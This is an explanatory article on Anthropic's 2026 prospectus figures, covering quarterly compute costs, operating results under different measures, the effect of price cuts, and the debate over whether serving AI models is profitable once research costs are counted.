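Outsiders got their first detailed look at such figures on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. An amended version a week later added third-quarter results. The 2026 results in it are unaudited, unlike the 2025 accounts.

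| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per dollar of that expense | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$567 million |

Anthropic calls the fourth column "compute efficiency". *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that it was less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025. Sacra points out that the ratio is not a serving margin, because the expense includes computing for research.

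The ratio can swing quickly because Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that starts paying for its aircraft when they arrive, whether or not it has filled the seats. In the second quarter, revenue grew by 144% and computing costs by 64%. In the third, revenue grew by 47%, while computing costs grew by 77%, largely because of expensive short-term compute.

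Whether Anthropic made a profit in the third quarter depends on which measure one uses.

| Measure | Third-quarter result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | −$23.3 billion | Nothing |
| Operating result | −$567 million | Interest and changes in the value of investors' notes |
| Operating result without donation charges | about $1.4 billion | Also about $2 billion for matching employees' gifts to charity with shares |
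| Adjusted operating result | about $2.5 billion | Also employees' pay in shares |

Most of the net loss came from notes that will convert into shares. As the company's valuation rose, the shares it owed these investors became worth more, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though the company pays no cash. This loss has no bearing on the cost of serving, but pay in shares does, because employees would presumably want more cash without it.

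*Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis in July, predicted that Anthropic's third-quarter profit would exceed $1 billion. The prediction was wrong if profit means the operating result, but correct on the two measures below it in the table.

Anthropic's accounts will also become harder to compare from one period to the next. The company used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Accountants treat such leases more like investments and spread their cost over time. Some of that cost may appear as interest, which the operating result excludes.

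### What the price cuts cost

Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without the cuts and discounts, the same usage would have brought in about $17.6 billion, and revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

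The $600 million is slightly more than the quarter's operating loss, but the price cuts did not necessarily cause that loss. Customers may have used more because prices were lower, and the newer models may have been cheaper to run. As PitchBook (2026) notes, a price cut comes out of the margin unless better hardware or fuller machines make up for it. A provider that relies on extra sales to recover the lost profit needs:

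extra sales needed = price cut ÷ (new price − cost of serving)

Anthropic cut the output price of its top model from $50 to $40 per million tokens. If a million tokens cost $10 to serve, profit per million would fall from $40 to $30, and Anthropic would have to sell 33% more tokens to earn as much as before. If a million tokens cost $25 to serve, it would have to sell 67% more. It would also need machines to produce the extra tokens, and machines were scarce for most of 2026.

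### Conflicting accounts of the split

Calculating a serving margin requires knowing how much of the computing expense went to customers' requests. Press accounts of Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 disagree about the total. Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research, a total of $12.1 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a total of $8.9 billion for both. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, gives the same total and says less than a third was for serving.

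The $8.9 billion figure looks reliable. The amended filing puts the expense at $18.808 billion for nine months and $9.863 billion for the third quarter, which leaves $8.945 billion for the first half. The $2.4 billion also fits Downing's account, since it would be 27% of that total. The $9.7 billion cannot be part of the total because it is larger. It may include researchers' pay and other costs besides computing, but that is a guess.

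It is also unclear what the $2.4 billion covers. Kahn says it rose by 135% in a year, while revenue rose about 14-fold. If both figures are right, the serving cost per dollar of revenue fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. Cheaper computing and better use of machines could explain much of that fall, but so could a change in which costs Anthropic assigns to serving. Until someone reconciles these figures with the filing's tables, a serving margin calculated from them would look more precise than it is.

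### A test that does not need the split

The totals alone can still show whether serving could have paid for itself. Serving makes money if its share of all operating costs is below a limit:

limit = revenue ÷ total operating costs

| Company and period | Revenue | Total operating costs | Serving paid for itself if its share of costs was below |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
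| Anthropic, 2025, projected | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | Any share |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered all of its operating costs, including research, so serving made money regardless of how those costs are divided. In the third quarter, serving made money if other costs were at least $567 million, and donation charges alone were about $2 billion. The first quarter is less certain, but serving would have lost money only if it accounted for more than 74% of all costs. That is very unlikely if, as Downing reports, most of the computing in the first half of the year went to research.

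The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from its projections to investors. The Information reported these projections, and the research group Epoch AI used them to break down the company's spending. The figures are $4.1 billion for training and a gross margin of 40%, which implies $2.7 billion for serving, or 28% of projected costs, well below the limit of 46%.

OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains that OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts became public through Zitron's reporting, which the Financial Times verified, rather than through a filing. They show that the company took in $13.07 billion that year and lost $20.92 billion on its operations, or $60.4 billion once items outside operations are counted. OpenAI's operating costs were therefore $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Revenue covered the cost of serving only if serving made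 up less than $13.07 billion of that total.

Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which also received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, where companies usually record serving costs. Microsoft both supplied computing and took a share of OpenAI's sales, so these payments may include more than serving costs.

Only rough estimates of OpenAI's 2026 sales are available. In July, Brookhart and colleagues put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion. Sacra estimated Anthropic's at $65 billion that month, which would leave about $35 billion for OpenAI. Neither estimate covers costs, and OpenAI has reportedly postponed its own share sale until 2027.

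Anthropic's filing also casts doubt on the earlier calculation that subscribers cost more to serve, on average, than they pay. That calculation relied on an estimate by Megalaa and colleagues that subscribers bring in about 10% of revenue, but subscriptions made up 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. With the other assumptions unchanged, subscribers would pay $21 of every $100 in revenue and cost about $13 to serve. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because the filing may count business plans that Megalaa and colleagues left out.

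### The case that research causes the losses

Anthropic's accounts for 2026 add to the evidence from price lists that serving is profitable. In each of the first three quarters, its revenue exceeded its entire computing bill, including computing for research. In the second quarter, revenue covered both this bill and the other costs of serving, such as support and resellers' fees.

Estimates of the serving margin have also risen steeply. SemiAnalysis, cited by the economist DeLong, estimated that Anthropic's margin rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year as hardware and software improved. After the October filing, Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* put the figure higher still. DeepSeek's theoretical margin of 84.5% for its own service in early 2025 shows that such a margin is at least technically possible for a service with heavy traffic. The definitions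 of margin probably differ, so these figures are better evidence that margins rose than of exactly how much.

The cash figures support a similar conclusion. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and $6.6 billion over nine months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Given how many answers it sold, it could not have kept so much if each one had cost more than it earned.

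On this view, a growing AI company reports losses because it pays for the next model while still selling the last one. Dario Amodei has illustrated this by treating each model as a separate company. In the simplified version below, each model brings in twice its training cost in the year after it is trained, and serving it costs a quarter of that revenue.

| Year | Revenue from the last model | Cost of serving it | Training the next model | Company's result |
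|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $50 million | $1 billion | −$850 million |
| 3 | $2 billion | $500 million | $10 billion | −$8.5 billion |
| 4 | $20 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Every model in the table earns more than it cost, but the company loses more each year until it stops increasing its training budget. Its losses in years 2 and 3 are therefore weak evidence of whether its customers pay enough.

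### The critics' case

In the same table, if the $10 billion model brings in only $8 billion, serving it costs $2 billion and the company loses $4 billion in year 4, even with flat research spending. If customers leave as soon as a rival has a better model, the company also has to keep spending $10 billion a year on research. Research is then as much a cost of staying in business as electricity, and a margin that leaves it out describes a company that does no research and could not survive for long.

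*Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. This figure supports the point less strongly than it seems to, because rapid growth alone would produce a similar one. Anthropic's revenue was about $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $11.6 billion two quarters later. If existing customers had kept spending the same amount on older models, new models would still have brought in 82% of the later total.

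Customer behavior and Anthropic's statements to investors are better evidence. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work to whichever has the better model for the task. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to complaints about several Opus models and to the strength of GPT-6 Astra. By his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, which would mean it can't treat research as optional.

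Critics also distrust the way companies divide their costs. Suppose a provider pays $100 for machines that spend half their time on customers' requests, 30% on training and 20% idle. Serving costs $50 if the provider charges the idle time to research, $70 if it charges that time to serving, and $62.50 if it divides the time in proportion to use. A company that wants to show a high serving margin has a reason to prefer the first method. DeepSeek charged its service only for the hours that servers spent on it, which raised its theoretical margin. The choice of method can change the serving margin substantially, but it cannot turn Anthropic's second quarter into a loss on serving, because revenue that quarter covered the costs of both serving and research.

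Critics also point to old contracts, because much of the computing behind the 2026 results was ordered before prices rose. Rents for H100s on one-year contracts rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. If all of a provider's computing costs rose that much, a serving margin of 75% would fall to 65%, and one of 40% would fall to 17%.

About half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion computing expense in the third quarter was for short-term capacity at high prices. If the other half had cost twice as much, the total would have been $14.7 billion. The company would have made a large operating loss, but its $17.0 billion of revenue would still have covered the computing expense. Today's prices may not be a fair guide to future costs, as rents had begun to fall by late November.

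Critics had a stronger case a year earlier. In 2025 Zitron obtained figures showing that Anthropic had paid Amazon $2.66 billion for cloud services from January to September, and he estimated its revenue for the same period at $2.55 billion. The filing later showed revenue of $2.545 billion, almost exactly his estimate. He also suspected that total computing costs were much higher than people thought, and the filing shows they were $4.4 billion, or $1.72 for each dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026 the ratio had reversed, and Anthropic took in $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing.

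Zitron's figures showed that Anthropic depended on investors at the time, but they could not show that serving lost money because they did not separate it from training. Anthropic's Amazon bill was already shrinking relative to sales, from more than twice his estimate of monthly revenue in January 2025 to 89% of it in September.

### Figures that would settle it

There is strong evidence that Anthropic makes money on serving in 2026, but it is still unclear how much it makes and whether that will cover the research needed to keep customers. Strauss and O'Reilly list several figures missing from the filing, including the number of tokens processed, the revenue and cost per token, and how much of the contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. The table adds others relevant to the dispute.

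| Point in dispute | Figure needed | Result that would support the critics |
|---|---|---|
| How far prices exceed the cost of serving | Revenue and full serving cost per token | A small gap once free users and idle machines are included |
| What resellers keep | Sales through each cloud company and payments to it | Fees that take most of the profit on resold tokens |
| How the company divides its costs | The rule for shared and idle machines, applied the same way each year | A margin that rises mainly because the rule changed |
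| Whether research is a running cost | Revenue from each model in the months after a better one appears | A rapid fall, even when the old model gets cheaper |
| Whether old contracts flatter the results | Average price of computing by the date of the contract | Much higher prices in the contracts that replace old ones |

US regulators already require oil and gas producers to report how much they produce, the average price they receive and their average cost of production, all under common definitions. Strauss and O'Reilly want similar reporting from AI developers, starting with a common definition of a token. Without one, a company's cost per token could stay level while its customers' documents became more expensive to process. This could happen with newer Claude models, which split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens.
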